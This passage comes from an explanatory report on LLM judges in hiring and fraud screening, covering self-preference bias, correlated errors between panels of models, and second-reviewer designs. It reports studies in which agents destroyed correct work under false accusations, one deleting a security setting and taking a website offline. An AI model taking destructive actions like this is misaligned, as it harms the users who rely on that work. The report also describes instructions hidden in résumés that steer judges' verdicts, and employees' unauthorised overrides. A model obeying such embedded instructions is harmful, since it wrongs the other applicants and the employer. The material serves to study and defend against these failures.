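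The result may reflect a preference for model-written text in general, rather than for the model's own writing, and comparisons between models point that way. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but by only 12 to 16 points after the adjustment. When Xu and colleagues used human judgments of quality instead, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant, although that sample was small.

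In simulated hiring rounds, each LLM judge shortlisted four of ten résumés, five of which had summaries written by people and five by the judge itself. Résumés with the judge's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. Each person's résumé was in the pool twice, once with each kind of summary, so every place on the shortlist could depend on writing style. Fewer places would probably depend on style among real applicants, whose qualifications differ.

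Telling the judge to ignore who wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82 to 61 points and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o's to 30, but two coin tosses in place of the small models would have reduced it to 41. Some of the improvement may therefore come from added noise, which would also make the panel worse at recognising a stronger applicant.

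### When every applicant uses a model

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when all applicants write with AI models, but not all with the same one. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10.

When the judges saw only the letter, they generally agreed on which models wrote best. Letters from Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters from Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 below it. When the judges also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the strongest remaining self-preference, at 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. Judges mainly rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement, and also the CV when they saw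 it.

Small differences can still affect applicants near the cutoff. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B for their letters and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. On average, about two more of the stronger candidates fell out of the top 25 than when everyone used Llama. Letters from a single model had already displaced about two, so the mismatch roughly doubled the number. "Stronger" means that the judge had scored the CV higher, which is not an independent measure of quality.

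The two lowest-ranked writers were small models that an applicant can run free on a laptop. Pagan and colleagues therefore expect people who can't pay for better tools to be at a disadvantage. The study included no letters written by people, so it doesn't show how applicants who write their own would rank.

### The two-ticket scheme

Detecting which applicants used a model is difficult, so Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, proposed having the employer's own model rewrite every résumé, which gives all applicants the same extra help. Software scores both the submitted and rewritten versions, and the applicant advances if either score passes the threshold.

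Suppose a qualified applicant's résumé passes with probability *a* after the applicant's own model has improved it. Each rewrite by the employer's model passes with probability *h*. With *k* rewrites, the applicant's chance is

1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *h*)^*k*

The values in the table are invented: *a* is 80% for an applicant with a good model and 40% for one with a weak model, and *h* is 80%.

| Versions scored | Applicant with a good model | Applicant with a weak model | Gap |
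|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted résumé only | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Plus one rewrite | 96% | 88% | 8 points |
| Plus two rewrites | 99.2% | 97.6% | 1.6 points |

Every further rewrite shrinks the gap by the same factor. Cohen and colleagues prove that it disappears as the number of rewrites grows, and that the two-ticket scheme makes hiring both fairer and more accurate. The proof depends on several assumptions:

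- The groups with better and worse access to models have equally good résumés before any rewriting.
- A rewrite replaces the style completely and leaves the facts unchanged.
- The scoring software is fixed, and improving any feature of a résumé never lowers its score.
- The employer sets the threshold so that no unqualified applicant can pass.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. If each version of an unqualified résumé has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 9.75% with two versions and 14.3% with three. The study's data show that this could happen. For a product manager job, rewriting by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3 raised the scores of unqualified résumés to about the level of untouched qualified ones. An employer that can't rule out such cases would have to raise its threshold and lose some of the benefit.

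The rewriting model could also invent facts. Cohen and colleagues instructed it not to, and they found no invented facts in a sample of the output. In their test on real technology résumés, the scheme improved fairness and accuracy. But an open-source program scored the résumés by measuring their relevance to a job description. An LLM judge might respond differently, particularly if it gives higher scores to text in the rewriting model's style.

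### Instructions hidden in résumés

Some applicants go further and use their résumés to tell the judge what to decide. A judge should treat everything in the file as evidence about the applicant, but a language model receives its instructions and the evidence in the same prompt. In their second study, Roy and colleagues tested this on the four models they had used to compare score formats.

One study of résumé screening reports that, without protection, instructions embedded in a résumé produced the requested verdict about 96% of the time. Clearly separating the résumé from the employer's instructions reduced this to below 6%. These figures do not describe every model. Three of the four models frequently followed the embedded instructions when unprotected. A simple warning stopped GPT-OSS-120B from following them, and stronger separation greatly reduced the problem for MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.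 Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow them even with a form of separation that worked for the others.

Employees can misuse the system too. When an unauthorised user asked for a mandatory qualification to be dropped, the models complied 65% of the time. Stating who could make exceptions reduced this to about 6%, and also marking the request as user text reduced it to about 1%. With both protections, three of the four models still followed every request from an authorised administrator.

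The models' explanations did not protect against these attacks. The researchers checked 93 cases in which an attack by an applicant or employee had reversed the verdict, and found a new problem in the justification every time. For example, a model that had correctly listed a qualification as missing might record it as present. Only eight of the 2,098 cases in which the verdict stayed the same had such a problem. The researchers decided on the attacks in advance, so an applicant who kept adjusting the text might succeed more often.

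## Combining several models whose errors overlap

A second model costs far less than a human reviewer, so an organisation that doesn't fully trust one LLM judge may add another. In the simplest arrangement, each judge reads the file without seeing the other's verdict, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts.

| Rule | Error it reduces | Error it increases |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only if both judges flag | False positives | Misses |
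| Flag if either judge flags | Misses | False positives |
| Flag if most of three or more judges flag | Both, if each judge is usually right and the errors are fairly independent | Errors on the kinds of case that most of the judges get wrong |

The right rule for combining two judges, like the right threshold, depends on which error does more harm. A bank worried about clearing a sanctioned person could escalate an alert whenever either judge would not clear it. An employer that shortlists only the applicants both judges would advance will wrongly advance fewer people but wrongly reject more.

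With a larger panel, the threshold for a verdict can be anywhere from a plurality to unanimity. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) describes this as a choice between permissive and restrictive voting. A restrictive rule leaves more cases without a verdict, and somebody else has to decide them.

Missing answers can also distort a vote. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged whether other models' output was valid, and an output needed at least eight yes votes to pass. A missing or unusable answer therefore counted as a no. When the researchers cut missing answers from 9.7% to 3.5%, the panel's largest error across six tested systems fell from 14.8% to 4.8%.

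### Two judges and 10,000 payments

The bank's judge flagged 90 of 100 fraudulent payments and 495 of 9,900 honest ones (5%). Suppose the bank adds a second judge with the same error rates and blocks a payment only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, both would flag 0.9² = 81% of the fraudulent payments and 0.05² = 0.25% of the honest ones, or 81 fraudulent payments and about 25 honest ones. Precision would rise from 15% to 77%.

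Two judges that find the same payments confusing will do worse than this. The correlation between their verdicts is

ρ = (P(both flag) − *p*²) ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*))

The top of the fraction is how much more often they flag together than independent judges would. The bottom is the largest value this excess can take, which occurs when the two verdicts are always identical. Rearranging gives

P(both flag) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

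With ρ = 0.5, both judges flag 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 85.5% of the frauds and 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 2.6% of the honest payments. The chance that at least one judge flags a payment is 2*p* − P(both flag), which gives the last two rows below.

| Rule | Error correlation | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | – | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Both must flag | 0 | 81 | 25 | 77% |
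| Both must flag | 0.5 | 86 | 260 | 25% |
| Either may flag | 0 | 99 | 965 | 9% |
| Either may flag | 0.5 | 95 | 730 | 11% |

Overlapping errors reduce both the benefit and the drawback of each rule for combining judges, and at a correlation of 1 the second judge has no effect. When both judges must flag a case, judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 catch about five frauds that independent judges would miss, but they also block ten times as many honest customers.

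The bank could easily miss this if it checked only how often the judges agree. On honest payments, independent judges with these error rates agree 90.5% of the time, and judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 agree 95.3% of the time. The bank also has to calculate the correlation separately for frauds and honest payments. If it combined the two groups, two accurate judges would seem to share errors simply because both recognise fraud.

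### How much models' errors overlap

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (June 2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how much errors overlap across more than 350 models. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

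More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. According to the regression for the first dataset, two models of average accuracy from different companies would share about 60% of their wrong answers, and two that were each one standard deviation more accurate would share about 74%. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points.

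Chance is a low standard because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably match more than a third of the time too. The 60% figure also can't replace ρ in the payment example. A yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, so two judges that are both wrong always match. The bank needs to know how often both judges are wrong on the same payment.

Kim and colleagues came closer to this with résumés. They had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job advertisements, and rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs themselves. They subtracted the human score from each model's score and treated the difference as the model's error. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the overlap, because any mistake in the human score appears in both models' errors. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

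*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated the same kind of correlation as in the payment example. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A value of 0.5 is therefore plausible for two language models, although no study here measured it on payments.

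### What more votes add

Kohli converted the correlation into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

With *k* = 9 judges and ρ = 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more judges can't raise it above 1 ÷ ρ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, though an organisation would need cases with known answers to find out which model is best. Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

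In July 2026, Yang and colleagues tested a way to predict how well a panel will do when its votes are correlated. Their panels consisted of one model asked the same question several times. They used a beta-binomial model, which assumes that each case has its own probability *q* of receiving a correct vote, close to 1 for easy cases and close to 0 for cases the model tends to get wrong. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters

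α = *p* × *s* and β = (1 − *p*) × *s*, where *s* = 1/ρ − 1

Here *p* is the accuracy of a single vote. The panel's predicted accuracy is the probability that more than half of its votes are correct. If ρ is close to 0, every case has nearly the same *q* and the votes are independent. If ρ is close to 1, nearly every *q* is 0 or 1, so further votes repeat the first one.

The correction reduced the typical error in predicted accuracy from 7.8 percentage points under the assumption of independence to 0.8 points on one dataset, and from 9.3 points to 0.4 on another. The researchers estimated ρ from the votes of the same panels, so an organisation that wanted to predict a new panel's accuracy would first have to measure ρ on past cases.

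Repeated votes by one model were highly correlated, at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models on the first dataset and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. All the tasks involved judging AI-written answers, usually by choosing the better of two, so these correlations may not hold when models judge files about people.

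By the same formula, if the bank added a third judge and all three were independent, a majority vote would flag 97 frauds and 72 honest payments, a precision of 58%. With a correlation of 0.5, it would flag 91 frauds and 424 honest payments, a precision of 18%, which is little better than using one judge.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, under a simple statistical model, a panel of judges with correlated errors has a minimum error rate that adding more judges cannot remove. If each judge is right 90% of the time and the hidden scores that determine their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would be wrong on about 3.5% of cases as a panel.

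Panels can still help a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any one of them. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model checked 300 claims five times, with the evidence in a different order each time. Taking the majority vote raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 196 but required about five times as much computation.

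### Different models, prompts and evidence

Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably make their errors more independent. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's study, the gap was much smaller, at about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. Pavlíček and colleagues found more overlap between a Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size (0.78, on a scale that adjusts for each model's accuracy) than between two Qwen models of different sizes (0.52). The two larger models were both too cautious, often refusing to decide where the smaller Qwen model gave a correct verdict.

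The evidence on prompts is also mixed. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that combining one model's verdicts under several wordings was more reliable than combining several models under one wording. *SynthAVE* found instead that a new prompt adds little compared with a new model family. Varying the wording may cancel out errors that depend on phrasing but leave those a model makes under any wording. Kohli found that rewording the prompt for all nine judges at once had almost no effect on the overlap in their errors. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

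Even recent models from different companies can make the same mistakes when judging people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 diagnose why pupils had struggled in 100 extracts from maths tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78 but with the human consensus diagnosis at only 0.52 to 0.60. A majority vote of the three models agreed with the human diagnosis at 0.57, no better than the best single model.

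All three models tended to conclude that a pupil had misunderstood a concept, even when the transcript had too little evidence for a diagnosis. In one case, the recording cut out before the pupil finished answering. The human raters made no diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. The human answers could be wrong, since the two raters' initial agreement was only 0.59. But they resolved their disagreements without seeing the models' answers, so the models' shared tendency did not influence them.

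Judges that read the same incomplete file can also miss the same thing. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) tested four models on finding numerical limits in companies' debt agreements, using passages that software had selected from 15,600 annual filings. When all four reported that a filing contained no such limit, they were wrong an estimated 5.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 9.2%).

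Gun traced all 16 of the sampled errors to something the models shared. In five cases, the software had not selected the relevant text. In eight, the prompt did not ask for that kind of clause. In the other three, the models had the right text, but a formatting rule discarded it or did not count it. A system that sent a reviewer only the cases where the models disagreed would have missed all 16 errors.

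The same problem arises with files about people. In Huyut's sanctions test, a second judge reading the alerts could not have found the listed people whose names raised no alert, but a judge that searched the list in a different way might have. If one fraud judge is given only the current payment and another is given the customer's history, a misleading detail in the payment is less likely to cause both to err. This is a sound reason to vary the evidence, but none of these studies did so for the same people and measured how much the correlation between the judges' errors fell.

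An organisation therefore has to measure the overlap on cases with known answers. If two judges each wrongly flag 50 of 1,000 honest payments and share 26 of these errors, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.5. If they share only two or three, their errors are close to independent. The judges' accuracy matters too, because a judge that guessed at random would also make independent errors. Pavlíček and colleagues obtained their largest gain, from 156 to 186 correct verdicts, by combining a larger Qwen model with the checking procedure whose errors overlapped least with its own. But the smaller Qwen model that made the final checks also got 186 right by itself, so the gain may have come from that model's accuracy rather than the low overlap.

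### When many employers use similar judges

Overlapping errors also matter when nobody deliberately combines the verdicts. Someone who applies to 20 employers is shut out only if all 20 reject the application, which happens more often if the employers' judges make similar errors.

Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews. When the employers used a random mix of language models, about 20% received none. If they had all used the same model, 75% would have received none, because every employer would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants.

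Many of these rejections may have been correct. The 60 résumés came from three fields, including web development and finance, but each simulated market had only one job description. All 20 employers could therefore reject a web developer for a finance job without sharing an error.

Data from real applicants show a similar pattern, although the judges were not language models. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose models scored applicants on how they played online games. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got a negative recommendation every time. With an average rejection rate of 42%, that share would have been roughly 3% if the decisions were independent. Among people who applied for ten, it was 4%. The models differed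 between positions, but pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so the models largely scored the same evidence.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed Kline and colleagues' experiment with large US companies and found that the companies' rejections were consistent with independent decisions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so human recruiters deciding independently would also tend to reject the same weak ones.

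Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that employers who share a judge don't leave more people out of work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will end up without a job whichever software the employers use. An applicant who ranks second at one company can rank first at the next, because the top applicant has already taken a job. The argument assumes that employers move down the list until they fill their vacancies. It does not apply to an employer that rejects everyone below a fixed score and leaves the job open.

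A second simulation by Kim and colleagues fixed the number of jobs. When employers all used one model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. But applying to 30 employers instead of one only about doubled an applicant's chance of being hired, compared with about a sevenfold increase when employers ranked people at random. Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the newest model from each company, even though those models' errors overlapped more than those of a random mix, so accuracy mattered more to employers than variety in this simulation.

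A fixed number of jobs doesn't protect a group that every judge ranks too low, because shared judges can still change who goes without a job. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found similar hiring biases in models from ten providers. It estimated that 12.2% to 21.7% of people would be rejected everywhere, depending on their demographic group. These figures come from multiple-choice prompts, not real applications.

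Combined figures can hide differences between positions. Across all positions in the pymetrics data, the selection rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for White applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

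## Second reviewers told to challenge the first verdict

Two models that read the same file often make the same mistake, so an organisation may give the second one a different task. For example, the second model may act as an adversarial checker, which looks for reasons the first verdict is wrong. In other designs, two models argue opposite sides, or software changes one fact in the file and runs the judge again.

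Any reviewer that can overturn verdicts will correct some mistakes and create others. Suppose the first judge is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *f* of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *s*

If the first judge is right 95% of the time, a second reviewer that corrects half of its mistakes but overturns 3% of its correct verdicts slightly lowers accuracy. The reviewer corrects 2.5% of all verdicts and makes 2.85% wrong.

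The effect also depends on which verdicts the reviewer sees. The bank's judge flagged 90 frauds and 495 honest payments, and missed 10 frauds. A reviewer that checks only the flagged payments can't find those 10. If it clears half of the flagged frauds and half of the flagged honest payments, precision stays at 15% and the bank misses another 45 frauds. The reviewer raises precision only if it clears false flags at a higher rate than correct ones.

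| Design | What happens | Errors it can catch | Errors it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind second opinion | A second model judges the file without the first verdict | Misreadings that only the first judge made | The second model's own misreadings |
| Adversarial checker | A second model reads the file, verdict and reasons, and looks for faults | Reasons that the file doesn't support | False objections, or approval of a wrong verdict because the checker has seen it |
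| Two advocates | Two models argue opposite sides and a third decides | Evidence for the other side that one judge overlooked | Wrong verdicts based on a persuasive but selective argument |
| Counterfactual check | Software changes one fact and the judge decides again | Verdicts that don't depend on the stated reason | Objections based on an unrealistic change |

### A blind second opinion

In this design, software sends the same file and criteria to a second model in a new session, compares the two verdicts, and escalates the case if they differ. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used a similar design to check medical claims. GPT-5.4 re-judged 906 verdicts by a weaker model, using the same prompt and source passages, so any gaps in those passages would affect both models.

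*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared ten ways of reviewing 30 documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. The documents were code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The study tested how well models find errors in these documents, not how well they check verdicts about people.

The table gives the results as percentages. Where two figures appear, the first is for when the reviewer saw only the document, and the second is for when the reviewer also saw the original request.

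| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the conversation that produced the document | 28 | 26 |
| Claude, asked again in that conversation | 23 | 21 |
| Claude, in a new session | 27 / 22 | 32 / 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 / 38 | 28 / 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 / 25 | 29 / 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 / 20 | 34 / 35 |

On average, a review by Claude produced about 1.2 true findings and 3.6 false ones, and a review by another company's model produced about 1.5 true and 3.8 false. The scoring software counted only planted errors as correct, so some of the "false" findings may be real errors that nobody planted.

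Asking Claude again gave the worst result, an F1 of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a new session with only the document. It was the only condition that differed significantly from that baseline. In the second request, the model was told that it might have missed something and should concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned. That instruction may have steered it away from real errors it had already found, so the result doesn't prove that every repeated review is harmful.

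Song also combined the findings of two reviews. A Claude review in a new session and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, and that difference could be due to chance. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. These comparisons count only true findings, but a second review also adds false ones.

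The Claude results are less certain than the others. Song excluded one batch of doubtful origin and could not check the rest against the model's raw output. The documents and answer key were in Korean, but many Claude reviews were in English, so the matching software may have scored them too low.

Running the same reviewer again also does little to remove false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), models rejected 167 correct programs and accepted only 28 of them, about one in six, when they judged them again. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that models reviewing hardware designs rarely missed faults but routinely rejected correct designs. It recommends combining different models instead of rerunning one.

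### A checker that sees the first verdict

An adversarial checker receives the file, the first verdict and the reasons for it. Its prompt lists specific faults to look for, such as a misread date or an ignored document. The checker then confirms the verdict or states an objection. If it objects, either the software reverses the verdict or another reviewer decides.

A checker that sees the first reviewer's reasons can test them against the file, but seeing the verdict can also influence its judgment. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using 441 messages from a company's compliance system. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them incorrectly and 219 correctly.

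GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, corrected 21.6% of the 222 misclassified messages when it judged them without seeing the earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. The researchers then attached wrong labels to the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.2%).

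Even with the label hidden, GPT-4.1 would not have been a useful replacement for the classifier. It corrected 48 of the classifier's mistakes but misjudged 52 messages that the classifier had got right, so a company that always accepted the second verdict would have made four more errors overall.

A warning to ignore earlier labels removed the average loss of accuracy on the 219 messages. In a separate test where GPT-4.1 scored a text summary, a similar warning did not reduce the effect of a low earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that it is safer to leave out the earlier verdict where the process allows. Every label they gave the model was wrong, so the experiment didn't measure how much a correct one would have helped. They also did not tell the model to challenge the label.

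Telling a model to be suspicious may only make it object more often. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that used a record, which sometimes had gaps, to check whether documents were up to date. The judges relied on the record and missed faults that it left out. When warned that it might be incomplete, the Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude judges caught most of those faults again, but their false alarms also returned to about the level seen without any record. The warning apparently changed which source the judges trusted without helping them tell when the record was wrong.

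### When a failed search counts as proof

Some checkers can also search outside sources. This could help verify an employer or qualification on a résumé, but only if the checker interprets missing records correctly.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested this problem with a mix of real and invented academic references. GPT-5.1 could run up to five database searches per reference. It tended to call a reference fake as soon as one search found nothing, although real papers are often missing from some databases.

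| Checker | Fake references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without searches | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Rule-based program | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain cases | 99.0% | 3.7% |

With searches, GPT-5.1's false positive rate was about nine times that of the rule-based program, but most of that difference existed before it could search, when its rate was already 41.1%. The effect of lookups is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose false positive rate rose about 3.4-fold, to 43.1%, when it could call the rule-based program as a tool.

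The cascade in the last row avoided the increase by sending only uncertain references to the language model. If 2% of references were fake, about 35% of the cascade's flags would be correct, compared with 4% of the flags from GPT-5.1 with searches. The cascade's figures are a best case because the researchers developed the rule-based program alongside the test.

A résumé checker that treated a failed search as proof of fabrication could wrongly accuse applicants whose former employers were small, foreign or no longer in business. Recent employers and qualifications may also be wrongly flagged. Without searches, GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. Reviewers in Song's study also sometimes objected that a real tool or feature did not exist. When a search fails, it is better to ask the applicant for evidence than to reject them.

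### Giving up correct work

A challenge can also make a model abandon a correct answer. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 365 tasks in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In each task, an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) began with correct work, then encountered a false claim that the work had caused a problem. The claim appeared in a message, file or other part of the workspace. The agent had evidence supporting the work but could not access the facts that would settle the dispute, so the safe response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

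The 14 models damaged the work in between 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7). The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stronger models often cited the evidence for the existing work and damaged it anyway. In one case, a manager blamed an approved security setting for a website fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement but deleted the setting, which took the secure site offline.

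An evidence rule told agents not to reverse verified work without new evidence that they could check independently. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, this reduced the share of damaged runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. Software that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in reduced it to 10.8%.

These agents changed files and settings rather than verdicts about people, but Yao and colleagues' refund judges were similarly swayed by unsupported claims. An organisation could require a checker to cite a fact from the file before it reverses a verdict. The experiment can't show how often such a rule would block valid corrections, because every accusation was false. An agent that ignored all objections would have scored perfectly, even though it would be useless for correcting real mistakes.

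### Two advocates before a deciding model

An advocate design assigns each side of a case to a different model, or to the same model with different instructions. For a flagged payment, one argues that it is fraudulent and the other that it is legitimate. Each may answer the other's argument before a third model decides. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives debaters a side to defend but also instructs them to accept the other's valid points.

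*Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed version of this approach, used to detect scam videos on YouTube. The prosecution and defence each write an opening argument and a reply. Software checks that every quotation appears in the video's text and that every cited frame exists. The judge then reads the checked arguments together with the original material.

Real quotations can still support a false conclusion. Two of the videos both link free gift cards to using an app for about 30 seconds. One is a scam that promises codes in return for installing apps, and the other shows an ordinary rewards scheme. An advocate could quote either video accurately and leave out the detail that explains how the viewer gets the reward. The researchers therefore measured how often such arguments changed a correct answer:

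misled rate = correct verdicts that become wrong after a misleading argument ÷ all verdicts that were correct before it

Wang and colleagues report that their system had fewer false positives than larger models and than versions of the same model trained without the debate, and that it was harder to mislead. But they trained the advocates and judge on thousands of labelled videos, so an organisation that only writes prompts for ordinary models can't expect the same benefit.

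The closest test on résumés is in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026). One model received the résumé and answered questions for the applicant, while another received the job advertisement and questioned the applicant's fit. Gao and Jiang compared this exchange with a single call to one model that received both documents. They used 600 constructed pairs of résumés and advertisements, divided equally into strong, borderline and weak matches.

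| Model | Strong matches advanced, one call / exchange | Borderline matches advanced, one call / exchange |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 192 / 186 of 200 | 8 / 50 of 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 189 / 184 of 200 | 15 / 29 of 200 |

Neither procedure advanced any weak matches. The exchange mainly helped borderline applicants, but with Claude Opus 4.7 it also rejected ten strong applicants whom the single call had advanced, while advancing five whom the single call had rejected.

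Gao and Jiang then lowered the single call's cutoff so that both procedures advanced similar numbers of borderline applicants. Of all the applicants advanced by either procedure, only 35% to 43% were advanced by both. The overlap between two runs of the same procedure was 57% to 87%. An employer that adopted the exchange would therefore interview different people, even if it held the same number of interviews.

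The study doesn't show which procedure was more accurate, because nobody established who deserved an interview. The exchange also needed about nine calls per borderline résumé and used a different rule to combine scores. Either difference could explain part of the result.

Discussion between models does not reliably narrow gaps in error rates between demographic groups. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) compared teams of models with the same models working alone on census records. In one debate, the gap in sensitivity was 6 percentage points, compared with 11 to 15 for the models alone. Another team had a gap of 17 points, larger than that of any of its members listed in the results.

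### Changing one fact

A counterfactual check tests whether a verdict depends on the reason given for it. Suppose a bank's LLM judge escalates an alert because a customer made six cash deposits just below a reporting limit. If software replaces the deposits with ordinary salary payments and the judge still escalates for the same reason, the explanation is unreliable. A paired audit also changes the input, but in a way that should leave the verdict the same.

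Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built such a check for money-laundering alerts:

1. The judge recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert and cites evidence for each reason.
2. Software checks that the cited evidence exists and that amounts and dates match it.
3. The model proposes a small change to a fact it relied on, such as removing a link to a suspicious account.
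4. Rules exclude impossible changes, and a separate program tests whether the change should affect the verdict.
5. The judge reads the altered alert. Its verdict and reasons should change to fit the new facts.

| System | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% |
| Conventional model of the payment network | 46% | 71% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% |
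| The same, with counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% |

Most of the language model's improvement came from the retrieved evidence. The checks raised precision by 4 points and sensitivity by 2, and the paper gives no margins of error for these gains. The checks affected the explanations more. When the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the model adjusted its answer appropriately 76% of the time with the checks and 57% without them.

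The alerts and transactions were synthetic, although one dataset came from a statistical model fitted to a Danish bank's records. The researchers also wrote the policy documents and generated the case notes. The datasets had no labels for "dismiss", "monitor" and "escalate", so the researchers approximated them from labels for suspicious and normal activity. They don't name the language models they used. They explain how to accept or reject an altered case, but not how a failed check should change the original verdict, so it is unclear why precision rose.

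A coherent judge can also be consistently wrong. If it treats every transfer abroad as suspicious, it will escalate an alert when the file contains such a transfer and dismiss the alert when software removes the transfer. It would pass the check while wrongly flagging many migrants who send money home.

### An audit stage with too little capacity

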